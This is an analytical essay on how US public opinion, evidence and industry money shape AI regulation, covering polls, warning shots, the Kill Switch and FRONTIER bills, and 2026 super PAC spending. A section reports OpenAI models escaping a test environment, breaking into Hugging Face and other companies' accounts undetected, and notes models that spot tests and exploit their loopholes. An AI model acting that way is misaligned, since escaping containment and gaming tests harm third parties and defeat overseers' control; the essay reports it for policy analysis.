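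Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, asks people which issue is "the most important facing America today". It uses a method called maxdiff, in which people repeatedly pick the most and least important items from short lists, and the firm combines their choices into a ranking of all the issues. Its *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) ranked AI 29th of 39 issues, although AI had risen more than any other issue in the past year. Its *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), made for the climate coalition America Is All In, ranked AI 30th of 40. Both sets of slides date from March 2026. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, repeated the 29th-place ranking in late June, so it can look more recent than it is.

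ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) attacked the first set of slides as a Democratic messaging document. ITIF is a Washington think tank with funding from technology companies, but its criticism has merit, because the last slide shows which kinds of campaign video about AI most increase support for Democrats. That is a good reason to distrust the firm's questions about greedy corporations, but not much reason to distrust AI's low ranking, since a firm promoting AI as a campaign theme would have preferred to find it near the top.

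In a poll for Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who campaigns for AI safety, AI came last of 13 issues that voters said they cared about (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). The poll surveyed 1,502 registered voters in September 2026, six months after the Blue Rose slides and well after Mythos had made the news. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his warnings about superintelligence, said that AI was not most Americans' top concern and should not be, according to 蕃新聞.

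AI ranks high in some surveys of public concern. According to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*, the research firm Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and just over a third put AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration. That question let people choose several concerns and asked about the future, both of which favour AI. An issue can also matter politically without ranking high. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* noted that AI ranked above guns, climate change and abortion in Blue Rose's polling, yet politicians in Washington don't think they can safely ignore those issues. Each has a minority of voters who care intensely, give money and turn out for primaries. AI safety has no comparable bloc yet, so a low rank is more of a handicap for it.

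### Did fear of losing control collapse?

Some campaigners say the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that studies how to mobilise the public on AI, found that concern about loss of control fell from 67 percent to 36 percent in two years. If so, the warnings of those years failed badly or even backfired.

Seismic's own researchers, however, wrote in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) that concern about loss of control was "holding steady" at around 60 percent, and they cited Seismic's survey as one of their sources. The survey interviewed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025. A single round of interviews cannot show a two-year fall, so the reported fall presumably comes from a comparison with an earlier survey that used different questions.

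American polls do not show a collapse either. Reuters and Ipsos asked related questions in 2023 (Reuters, *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say*) and 2025 (Ipsos, *Most Americans support government regulation of AI*). The two polls from autumn 2026 also covered the subject.

| Date | Respondents | View | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Americans | AI could threaten civilization | 61% | Reuters |
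| August 2025 | Americans | AI will have unpredictable consequences that people ultimately cannot control | 67% | Ipsos |
| September 2026 | Adults | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| October 2026 | Registered voters | Worried that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future | 62% | 蕃新聞 |

The polls' wording and samples differ too much to establish a trend, but none of the figures is close to 36 percent. The reported fall may come from comparing everyone who was concerned in one year with only the most concerned in another, though this is a guess. In the Quinnipiac poll, for instance, 73 percent were concerned but only 38 percent were very concerned. Until someone produces the two original questions, the reported fall should not count as evidence about public opinion, or about whether campaigners should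 talk about extinction.

### When opinion changes policy

Political scientists disagree about how far governments follow public opinion. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, examined 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed changes in US national policy and checked whether each change happened within four years. The views of middle-income people made almost no difference to the outcome once the study accounted for the views of affluent people and organised interest groups. Changes happened about 18 percent of the time when a fifth of affluent people supported them, and about 45 percent of the time when four-fifths did.

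Critics replied that the middle and the affluent mostly want the same things. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that the two groups were on the same side of about nine questions in ten. On the rest, the affluent won only slightly more often. Omar Bashir argued in *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015) that when two groups' opinions are so similar, the original test can badly underestimate the influence of the middle. Gilens and Page answer that people who get their way only because richer people agree with them have little power.

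This dispute matters less for AI than it seems to, because elites and the rest of the public both support regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg compared elites (people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs) with everyone else. The elites favoured safety less strongly, but still favoured it, and were keener on government authority. The findings about interest groups and inertia are more worrying for advocates of regulation. Gilens and Page found that even when 80 percent of the public wanted a change, it happened less than half the time. A federal AI law would be a change from the status quo, and much of the industry opposes the stricter versions.

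Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) explains why it matters whether voters care about an issue. It found that managers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan usually got the corporate takeover rules they preferred. Few voters were interested, so legislators had little to gain from learning a technical subject and deferred to the people who already knew it. Executive pay was different because it made voters angry, and a politician could win votes by attacking it. Rules for frontier AI look more like takeover rules because they are technical, most voters could not name one, and the companies supply much of the expertise.

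Business can still win on salient issues. In 2011, when anger at banks was still high, the European Commission proposed a tax on financial transactions. Eleven governments agreed to go ahead with it but never did. Lisa Kastner's *Business lobbying under salience* (2018) attributes much of this to the financial industry's lobbying, which worked even under public scrutiny. A broader study of American states, Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips's *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), supports a moderate version of Culpepper's claim. Across 39 policies, state law matched majority opinion only about half the time, but more often on salient issues.

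Politicians may also be wrong about what voters want. For *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), David Broockman and Christopher Skovron surveyed 3,765 American state politicians in 2012 and 2014 about opinion in their own districts. On issues such as gun control, politicians of both parties greatly overestimated how conservative their constituents were, and Republicans made the largest errors. One likely reason is that conservative citizens contacted politicians more.

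None of their nine issues concerned AI, and the bias may not carry over to AI. In *The People Think What I Think* (2024), Alexander Furnas and Timothy LaPira studied unelected elites such as lobbyists and civil servants. They misjudged the public just as badly, but in no consistent ideological direction. Instead, they tended to assume the public agreed with them. If legislators do the same, those who doubt the value of AI regulation will underestimate public support for it, and those who favour it will assume the public already does too.

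### Permission to act

Some advocates think public concern can move governments even when AI has little salience for voters and does not decide elections. In their view, many politicians already lean towards regulating AI but fear that voters will think them hostile to business or technology. They argue that a poll showing broad support can reassure these politicians that backing a bill will not hurt them.

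The best direct test of whether public opinion moves legislators comes from New Mexico. In 2008, before a special session of the state legislature, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 residents about the governor's spending proposals. They sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011) reports that legislators who received the results were much more likely to vote in line with their constituents than those who did not.

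In a later study, *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials* (2021), Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter offered 2,346 American legislators an online dashboard showing public opinion in their districts. Only 11 percent opened it, and those who did were no better afterwards at judging what their constituents thought.

The two results may be compatible. The New Mexico legislators were about to vote on specific proposals and probably had little other information about local opinion. The dashboard covered familiar national issues, on which most politicians had already made up their minds. AI is still new enough to resemble the New Mexico case, so a poll of one senator's district on the bill in front of her should influence her more than another national survey. The question has to be about that bill, because a senator who knows that 74 percent of voters want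 a bipartisan agency still knows very little about whether they would support outside audits.

Politicians who support AI regulation also have to fear industry spending against them. An industry-backed group spent $8 million against Bores when he ran for Congress in Manhattan in 2026. Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly meant to warn other politicians that they will become targets if they lead a push for regulation without the industry. Favorable polls don't remove that threat, but it did not work very well in this race. Micah Lasher, who beat Bores in the Democratic primary, promised to pursue the same AI regulation, so he evidently thought the position was safe, at least with Manhattan Democrats.

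Public support for regulation explains the timing of government action poorly. In August 2025, 68 percent of Americans told Ipsos that the government should regulate AI to ensure public safety. The White House opposed regulation until the following spring and began to intervene only after Anthropic withheld Mythos. Navigator Research measured a rise of only six points in support for more regulation between December 2025 and October 2026. Support that already existed in the summer of 2025 cannot explain why officials changed course the following spring, although it may have made the change less risky for them once they had another reason to act.

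## Can evidence persuade sceptics, or does it take an accident?

A politician who knows that voters would support a law still has to decide whether the danger is real enough to justify it. Researchers keep offering evidence, but many people who worry about AI no longer expect it to persuade politicians. They think governments will act only after an AI system has killed people or done enormous damage, and some hope for a small disaster in time to prevent a large one.

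### The evidence dilemma

Ball and Wiblin were arguing about what *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench rules that do not work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

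Waiting to regulate AI is harder to defend because the evidence about its risks doesn't reliably improve with time. In some areas it has improved. Bengio and colleagues report more signs of criminals and state-linked groups using AI in real cyberattacks. In 2025 several companies also added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. But testing itself has become less reliable, since models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A clean result is therefore less reassuring than it used to be, and the evidence could get worse while a government waits.

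### When is a demand for evidence fair?

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he wrote that California's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes him as one of many people who want evidence before regulation. They also include members of Congress from California, who had told him there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties.

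Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 16 co-authors argued more carefully that year for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies, which leaves room for milder rules on weaker evidence. They also wanted research on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond what people can already do without it. If a search engine already gives a would-be poisoner the same instructions, restricting a chatbot achieves little. A government might do more good by making the suppliers of dangerous materials check their customers.

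Casper and colleagues reply that a high standard of proof leads governments to neglect certain risks. Companies choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft patched it without publishing a report on what went wrong. Lawyers advise firms not to write down the dangers they notice, because the documents may be used in court. And there is no data on an unprecedented harm until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger's nine successful flights helped engineers disregard safety warnings before the tenth.

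They also think the demand for evidence can be dishonest. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research to put off regulation. S. J. Green, who was head of research at British American Tobacco and helped run its campaign, later described a demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay".

The comparison with tobacco is unfair to some of today's sceptics. The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer in men, so the industry was denying existing evidence. People who doubt loss of control over AI are mostly pointing out that there is no evidence for it yet. Casper and colleagues also object that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors, including a vice president at Meta, had company ties that the article did not disclose. Those ties are a good reason to read the article warily, but they do not make its argument wrong.

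### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues propose regulating first in ways that produce the missing evidence. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a compulsory nutrition label is a process rule. Weak evidence can be a fair reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to require labels sooner, because labels supply information.

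They list 15 measures of this kind. For example, developers would register frontier models with the government, report on their risk assessments, document how to shut a system down, and report incidents. In February 2025 the EU had nine of the 15 fully in place, while Britain and the United States each had one, a government institute that studies AI risks. American states have since added several more.

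The distinction also helps with Ball's complaint about computing thresholds. A badly placed threshold could do real damage if it triggers a ban, but if it triggers only a duty to register, the worst result is that some companies do more paperwork than legislators intended. Opponents might answer that registration is the first step towards a ban. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded legislators to go further, and that a democracy should not need protection from information.

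Supporters of evidence-based policy want similar measures. They want companies to test models before release and disclose more about their safety practices, and outside researchers who probe the models to have legal protection. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, also argued that evidence should include simulations, historical comparisons and theoretical prediction, not only observed harm. Newsom signed SB 53 three months later, though perhaps not because of the report, since SB 53 was milder than the bill he had vetoed.

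A weakness of evidence-producing rules is that somebody has to decide which results would justify stricter ones. If legislators wait for the results to decide, a determined sceptic can call any of them inconclusive. An if-then rule sets the response in advance, so people who disagree about whether a dangerous ability will appear can still agree on what to do if it does. But it helps little with a danger that gives no measurable sign before it causes harm.

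### What commenters bring to regulators

American regulators get some of their evidence from public comments. When an agency proposes a rule, it publishes the proposal, anyone may comment in writing, and the agency must consider the comments before finalizing the rule. Agencies also invite comments when they only want information. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines who supplies evidence this way.

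The researchers searched for federal notices about AI, found 208, and kept the 40 that were closely related to it and had led to a government response such as a report or guidance. These had drawn 13,698 comments. Excluding those shorter than two pages, duplicates from mass campaigns and some others left 2,664. The researchers used a language model to identify the sources each comment cited. When checked against documents they had labelled by hand, it found 81 to 90 percent of the citations, and about a fifth of those it identified were wrong. They then used a statistical model to compare types of commenter, allowing for the length of each comment, the organisation behind it and the notice it answered.

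Comments from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length. Individuals cited the least. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did, while businesses mostly cited websites. About 42 percent of the research citations were to preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review, and no type of commenter relied on them significantly more than another. More than half of the commenters cited their own organisation's work at least once, but 38 commenters, including universities and civil society groups as well as companies, made 55 percent of these self-citations.

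Tran and colleagues infer that companies are not using comments to overwhelm regulators with technical material, which is one way regulatory capture might work. The data support this. They also argue that businesses' sparse citations conflict with the industry's own calls for evidence-based policy, but this is harder to establish. The business category includes any company that commented, and the study does not check whether the companies that demand evidence are the ones that fail to supply it. Trade associations cite more legal and government sources than businesses do, so companies may rely on them to cite sources.

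The study's title comes from a distinction between "issue advocates", who narrow a policymaker's options, and "honest brokers", who widen them. Tran and colleagues count civil society groups as honest brokers because these groups cite every kind of source. But a group can cite many kinds of source in support of a single option, and the researchers did not record which options the comments endorsed.

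They also could not test whether any of this evidence influenced regulators. They cite a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, who said they valued comments that contained data. They also cite a less encouraging study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of the times an agency mentioned a comment, it did not change the binding text. Agencies may discuss comments largely to protect themselves in court.

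### Laws that followed accidents

American drug regulation is the best-known example of law following disaster. Around 1960, doctors in dozens of countries gave pregnant women a sedative called thalidomide, which caused severe malformations in about 10,000 babies. In 1962 Congress unanimously passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which made companies prove that a new drug worked before they could sell it.

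But Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959 and already had a bill, which his opponents had gutted in committee a few weeks before thalidomide became front-page news. The United States had also escaped most of the harm, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had used a 1938 law to withhold approval. The scandal revived Kefauver's bill, even though the bill was mainly about something else. Thalidomide worked well as a sedative, so the amendments' requirement to prove that drugs work would not have stopped it. The economist Sam Peltzman later estimated that the amendments cut the number of new drugs introduced each year by more than half, though other economists dispute how much of the fall they caused.

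The accident at Three Mile Island did far less harm. In March 1979 a reactor in Pennsylvania partly melted down and released a little radiation, and researchers have not clearly established any effect on people's health. AI researchers call this sort of event a warning shot, an incident that reveals a larger danger while doing limited harm. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing operating licences for about a year and demanded better training, redesigned control rooms and emergency plans. It could respond quickly because it already had inspectors and legal authority over every commercial reactor in the country, but no American agency has comparable authority over frontier AI.

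### Acting early, and failing to act late

Governments began to protect the ozone layer before anyone had shown that its loss was hurting people. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons, the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. Casper and colleagues point out that this prediction prompted scientists to look for the damage. The United States banned most aerosol uses in 1978. British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, before researchers had firmly established that the gases caused the hole. The treaty required its members to review the science at least every four years, and they repeatedly tightened its limits on the gases.

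Restraining AI would be harder than limiting CFCs. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, backed international limits in 1986 and expected to sell the substitutes. No AI company has a substitute for frontier models that it would be equally happy to sell.

Covid did not transform the world's defences against pandemics, which suggests that a disaster alone is not enough to change policy. The World Health Organization estimates that it led to nearly 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021. President Biden's administration proposed spending $65 billion to prepare for the next pandemic, but Congress provided only a fraction of that. Congress did create a White House office for pandemic preparedness, but by 2025 the office had almost no staff. In May 2025 the WHO's members adopted a pandemic agreement but postponed the hardest part, on sharing pathogens and the vaccines developed from them. The United States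 had already announced that it was leaving the organisation.

This response was weak partly because people never agreed on what had gone wrong. Those who blamed a laboratory leak wanted limits on risky research, while those who blamed a market wanted controls on the wildlife trade. Many Americans also came to resent the government's restrictions more than they feared another virus.

The ozone treaty disproves the claim that governments act only after mass harm, and Covid shows that mass harm may not be enough to make them act. After thalidomide and Three Mile Island, reform came quickly because a bill or an agency was ready beforehand. A handful of famous cases cannot show how often disasters lead to laws.

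### What would make a warning shot work?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in a 2017 essay that no event would serve as a fire alarm for advanced AI. People who see smoke in a room often stay put because nobody else is moving, and an alarm makes it socially acceptable to leave.

An incident works as a warning only if people hear about it, see it as a sign of something worse, and know of a remedy that someone could enact. The second condition is probably the hardest to meet. Someone who thinks of AI as ordinary software will regard each misbehaving model as just another bug. Campaigners who are waiting for an accident to persuade sceptics may therefore be disappointed unless they have explained the danger beforehand.

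A new AI ability can alarm people without an accident. In 2023 ChatGPT and its successors had done little harm, yet President Biden issued an executive order on AI safety and governments met at Bletchley. Ball changed his view of the timing after seeing o1-preview, and Mythos alarmed officials before anyone had used it in a serious attack. But this kind of alarm can fade, and President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025.

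In 2026 some campaigners argued, more optimistically, that politicians who understood the risk from AI would act before a catastrophe, because it threatens their own lives. Politicians could expect to survive most past disasters and respond to public anger afterwards, but they could not expect to survive human extinction. On this theory, they would therefore treat the risk like a possible war. Its supporters compare AI to nuclear weapons, whose power governments recognised before anyone had detonated one.

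The history of nuclear weapons is not very reassuring, because leaders who understood the danger early responded by building the bomb. The physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill in 1944 to consider international control, and a group of scientists in Chicago made a similar appeal in June 1945, a month before the first test. Neither appeal changed policy. In June 1946, after destroying Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the United States presented the Baruch Plan to put atomic energy under an international authority, but the Soviet Union would not accept it. A politician who believes that superintelligence could kill him may likewise decide that his own country has to build it first.

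### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models left a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, before it knew who was responsible, and OpenAI announced on July 21 that its models had done it.

This incident was close to an ideal warning shot, because the harm was limited, the company admitted what had happened, and researchers had been predicting something similar for years. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of points on which AI researchers agree, says that researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and had long known how to mitigate them, but that market incentives alone were not enough to prevent them.

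In *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, Kahn and Forlini (2026) collected reactions the day after OpenAI's announcement. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, said the incident should be a wake-up call about loss of control, because no human had directed the models and the harm was real. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, thought it might not lead to regulation by itself but would add to the alarm that Mythos had caused a few months earlier.

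Others drew different lessons from the same facts. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wanted fewer restrictions on models, because his staff had used a Chinese model to analyse the attack after American ones refused to help. Several security specialists mainly blamed OpenAI for building a poor test environment.

Members of Congress responded within days. On July 23, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow or stop them, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown. On the same day, six House members from both parties proposed the FRONTIER Act, with its independent audits. The White House said only that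 the president's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026).

On July 31, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House cybersecurity subcommittee wrote to Sam Altman to request a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). They worried that the models had overcome OpenAI's controls and that the company had apparently not noticed in time to stop them. By then OpenAI had also revealed that its models had compromised accounts at other companies.

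### Would the bills have helped?

The Kill Switch Act might not have applied to the July breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and that the bill covers systems a company offers to others. The breach began during a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. MIRI complained of the same gap in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. A shutdown order would have been little use anyway while OpenAI did not know anything was wrong.

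The bill does have serious penalties. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day. Companies would also have 15 days to report a covered incident. But as with the drug amendments of 1962, the bill's provisions do not match the accident that built support for it.

The FRONTIER Act fits better, since it counts loss of control as an incident even if nobody gets hurt. But the idea predates the incident. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) had reported on June 4 that Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, were working on a broader draft called the Great American AI Act. Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) traced the new bill to that draft. Senator Warner had also proposed compulsory testing before OpenAI's announcement. The incident gave these politicians a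 chance to promote ideas they already had, much as the thalidomide scandal did for Kefauver.

The bill's Republican sponsors also gave reasons that had little to do with rogue models. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Obernolte as promising "clear rules of the road" for developers and continued American leadership. The summary he and his colleagues provided adds that uniform standards would avoid a patchwork of state rules. A Republican could support the bill for these reasons without thinking loss of control was likely.

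In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026), Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University, argues that hype about the incident was steering regulators towards the wrong fixes. She observes that OpenAI presented the incident as a story about extraordinarily capable models, so its apology also served as an advertisement shortly before it planned to sell shares to the public. She does not think OpenAI staged the breach, but she worries that legislators who accept its account will favour a kill switch and overlook that the company had lowered its models' safeguards for the test and failed to contain the models properly.

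Klonick would rather see compulsory incident reports, independent audits of how companies test and contain their models, liability for harm to third parties, and security standards for internal testing. Like Ball, she fears that a poor choice would be hard to reverse. She gives the example of website cookie notices, which remain in use although people know they achieve little.

This is a good objection to the Kill Switch Act, but a much weaker one to the FRONTIER Act, which includes audits and incident reports. Klonick also draws too sharp a line between a powerful model and a careless company. This carelessness becomes more dangerous as models become more capable, because a weak model could not have exploited it. Still, her proposals may appeal to sceptics, because a legislator who doubts that AI will go rogue can support them on the grounds that companies sometimes cut corners.

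### Where the bills stood in December

On September 17, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The day before, according to the Associated Press, the House had passed a bill on how data centres affect energy costs. Voters are more likely to notice their electricity bills than a missing audit requirement.

OpenAI's public position changed. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported on September 15 that the company supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, the first time it had backed a federal requirement for outside audits. The incident may have contributed, but OpenAI had already supported some state laws, and the bill as introduced would have stopped states from adding new audit and incident-reporting duties. In November, Trahan proposed a revision that would let stricter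 state laws stand, but no new bill text had appeared by the end of the month.

The Kill Switch Act was still in the Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ended. He had gained influence on November 18, when House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post. On December 1 he told the industry and the administration, "You're gonna get regulated." He also planned to release a separate bill on testing and disclosure before the end of the year, according to *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch* (Saxena, 2026).

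But Lieu was hardly a sceptic before the incident. He and Obernolte had led the House's AI task force together in the previous Congress. A politician who opposed federal rules before July and voted for them afterwards would be better evidence that warning shots change minds, but the House had not yet voted on either bill. Any bill that fails to pass before the new Congress convenes on January 3 will have to be reintroduced.

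## Can industry opposition be overcome, and does delay strengthen it?

While these bills were still in committee, AI investors and executives spent tens of millions of dollars to influence which legislators would vote on future ones. Political scientists have a standard explanation for why such spending can defeat a policy that most people want, and the American elections of November 2026 are a good test of it.

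### Why a few firms can beat millions of people

Suppose a proposed rule would cost five firms $1 billion each and benefit 100 million citizens by $100 each. The benefits would total $10 billion and the costs $5 billion, so a legislature that simply compared the totals would pass it.

Now suppose one firm can cut the rule's chance of passing by ten percentage points by spending $25 million on lobbying and campaigns. On average, this saves the firm a tenth of the $1 billion the rule would cost it, or $100 million, four times what it spent. The same ten points cost each citizen $10 on average, or $1 billion in total. If each citizen gave a dollar, together they would outspend the firm four to one. But no citizen can change the outcome alone. If influence is proportional to spending, a single dollar shifts the chance of passage by four billionths, which is worth $4 to the firm and less than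 a ten-thousandth of a cent to a citizen.

Mancur Olson made this argument famous in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Citizens get the benefit of a rule whether or not they campaigned for it, so most leave the campaigning to others. Firms are tempted to do the same, since four of them save $100 million each if the fifth pays for the campaign. But one member of a small group may gain enough to act alone, and the members can see who isn't contributing. The economist George Stigler went further in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that industries usually get the regulation they want. He found that in the early 1930s, American states tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned more trucks and where railways had less to fear from truck competition.

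James Q. Wilson thought this was too simple, because in the 1960s and 1970s Congress had passed many laws that industries opposed. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), he sorted policies by who bears the burden and who benefits.

| | Few people gain | Many people gain |
|---|---|---|
| **Few people pay** | Two organised sides fight, as in labour law | An industry resists and the public is unorganised, as with car safety |
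| **Many people pay** | An industry gets a favour that few notice, as with farm price supports | Parties compete for the general vote, as with state pensions |

Rules on frontier AI mostly resemble car safety rules. Wilson argued that such laws need a "policy entrepreneur" who can rouse a scattered public, often with the help of a scandal. Ralph Nader did this for car safety. His book *Unsafe at Any Speed* came out in 1965, and General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him. After this became public, the company's president apologised at a Senate hearing in 1966. Congress passed a car safety law that year, though anyone judging by the carmakers' money alone would have expected it to fail.

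### Callander's race

Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, asks what happens to this contest as an industry grows. Steven Callander, a political economist at Stanford, describes a race in which a policymaker tries to learn how to regulate a new technology before the industry becomes strong enough to stop her. He sets it out in words, and the argument has five steps:

1. The policymaker wants what is best for society but doesn't yet know which rule would achieve it.
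2. She can learn about most harms only by seeing people use the technology, so she learns faster when the industry grows faster.
3. Growth also gives the industry political power.
4. The industry uses that power to block rules it dislikes.
5. By the time she knows the right rule, she may no longer be able to pass it.

An established technology poses no such problem, because she can impose the right rule at once.

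A little notation brings out a consequence that is easy to miss. Let *K* be the size at which the industry has taught the policymaker enough to regulate well, and *B* the size at which it can block her. She succeeds only if

*K* < *B*.

This condition does not depend on how fast the industry grows. On these assumptions, slowing the industry would also slow her learning, so she would reach the same impasse a few years later. A slowdown helps only if researchers can learn about harms in the extra time without wide use of the technology, and Callander thinks they can learn only a limited amount in laboratories. Otherwise she has to lower *K*, by learning more from an industry of a given size, or raise *B*, by making it harder for the industry to turn size into power.

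Callander concentrates on raising *B*. He argues that an industry's power depends on the number of votes among its companies, suppliers and customers, on how sympathetic the public is, on money, and on where its voters live. A rich industry can therefore be politically weak. One of his proposals is to give authority over AI to an independent agency, which is harder for lobbyists to pressure than a legislature. He asks how different finance would look if Congress had created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau before the malpractice of the 2000s instead of after it. At the least, legislators could put one existing agency in charge so that companies can't choose a friendly one. He admits that the industry might capture the agency.

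He also proposes shaping the market so that the companies with the most money are not also the ones with the most workers and public goodwill. Regulators might do this partly by choosing whether to regulate the developers of language models or the companies that build apps on them.

This is a good argument for setting up an agency early, but not for writing detailed technical rules early. Callander warns that the first companies in a market will lobby for standards that suit their own technology. Later companies may copy that technology because it is politically safer, leaving better approaches untried. Ball has a similar worry about early safety laws. The registration and reporting duties that Casper and colleagues recommend fit the model better, since they lower *K* without choosing a technology.

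The chapter offers almost no evidence that growth reliably brings political power. Its main example is the cryptocurrency industry, which used the huge market value of its largest firms to make the biggest political contributions of the 2024 American elections.

### An industry that disagrees with itself

All five firms in the invented example want to defeat the rule, but real AI companies disagree about regulation. Callander hopes for such a split because a divided industry would be weaker, and its members might reveal what they know about the technology while lobbying against each other. However, he also cites his own work with Hongyi Li, which found that policymakers have more trouble getting companies to share what they know about harms when the market is more competitive, so the second benefit is doubtful.

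By 2026 the split had produced two networks of super PACs, American campaign groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. One, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and federal preemption of state laws. It launched in August 2025 with about $100 million, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million, according to the guide *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026).

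The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic. Anthropic's role is less direct than headlines about a war between two AI companies suggest. Gage reports that the company gave $40 million to Public First Action, the network's nonprofit arm. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* had reported $20 million, so the larger figure presumably includes later money. According to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending its donation on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million himself, and some of its researchers also gave to the super PACs. The restriction matters less than it seems to, because a nonprofit with $40 million for its other work can more easily ask other donors to pay for campaigns.

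Someone who suspects regulatory capture could see Anthropic's money as an attempt to burden its rivals. Even so, Leading the Future could no longer present its view as the industry's, and supporters of AI regulation had far more money than Olson's theory would predict.

### How much did they spend?

Published totals range from about $50 million to $250 million, mainly because some include cryptocurrency. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, gives the largest total, of which about $170 million was crypto money. The remaining $80 million or so for AI agrees with Stan's figure of $79 million, which comes from White's own database.

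| Total | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $250 million | Crypto and AI super PACs together | White |
| $79 million | AI super PACs, across 68 House and Senate seats | Stan |
| $72.3 million | AI super PACs, on Transformer's count as of November 6 | Gage |
| $50.7 million | Leading the Future and Public First, primaries only | Sledge |

The gap between $79 million and $72.3 million is small enough that it could come from counting different groups as AI groups, or from late filings.

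Gage divides the $72.3 million into $27.9 million from the side that favours light regulation and $44.4 million from groups that want stricter rules. The citizens in the invented example raise nothing, but here the side closer to most voters' views spent more. Much of that money came from people in the AI industry, so it doesn't show that the public had organised itself. Guardrails Alliance, though, which tries to make taking AI money politically damaging for candidates, drew on teachers' unions as well as AI workers.

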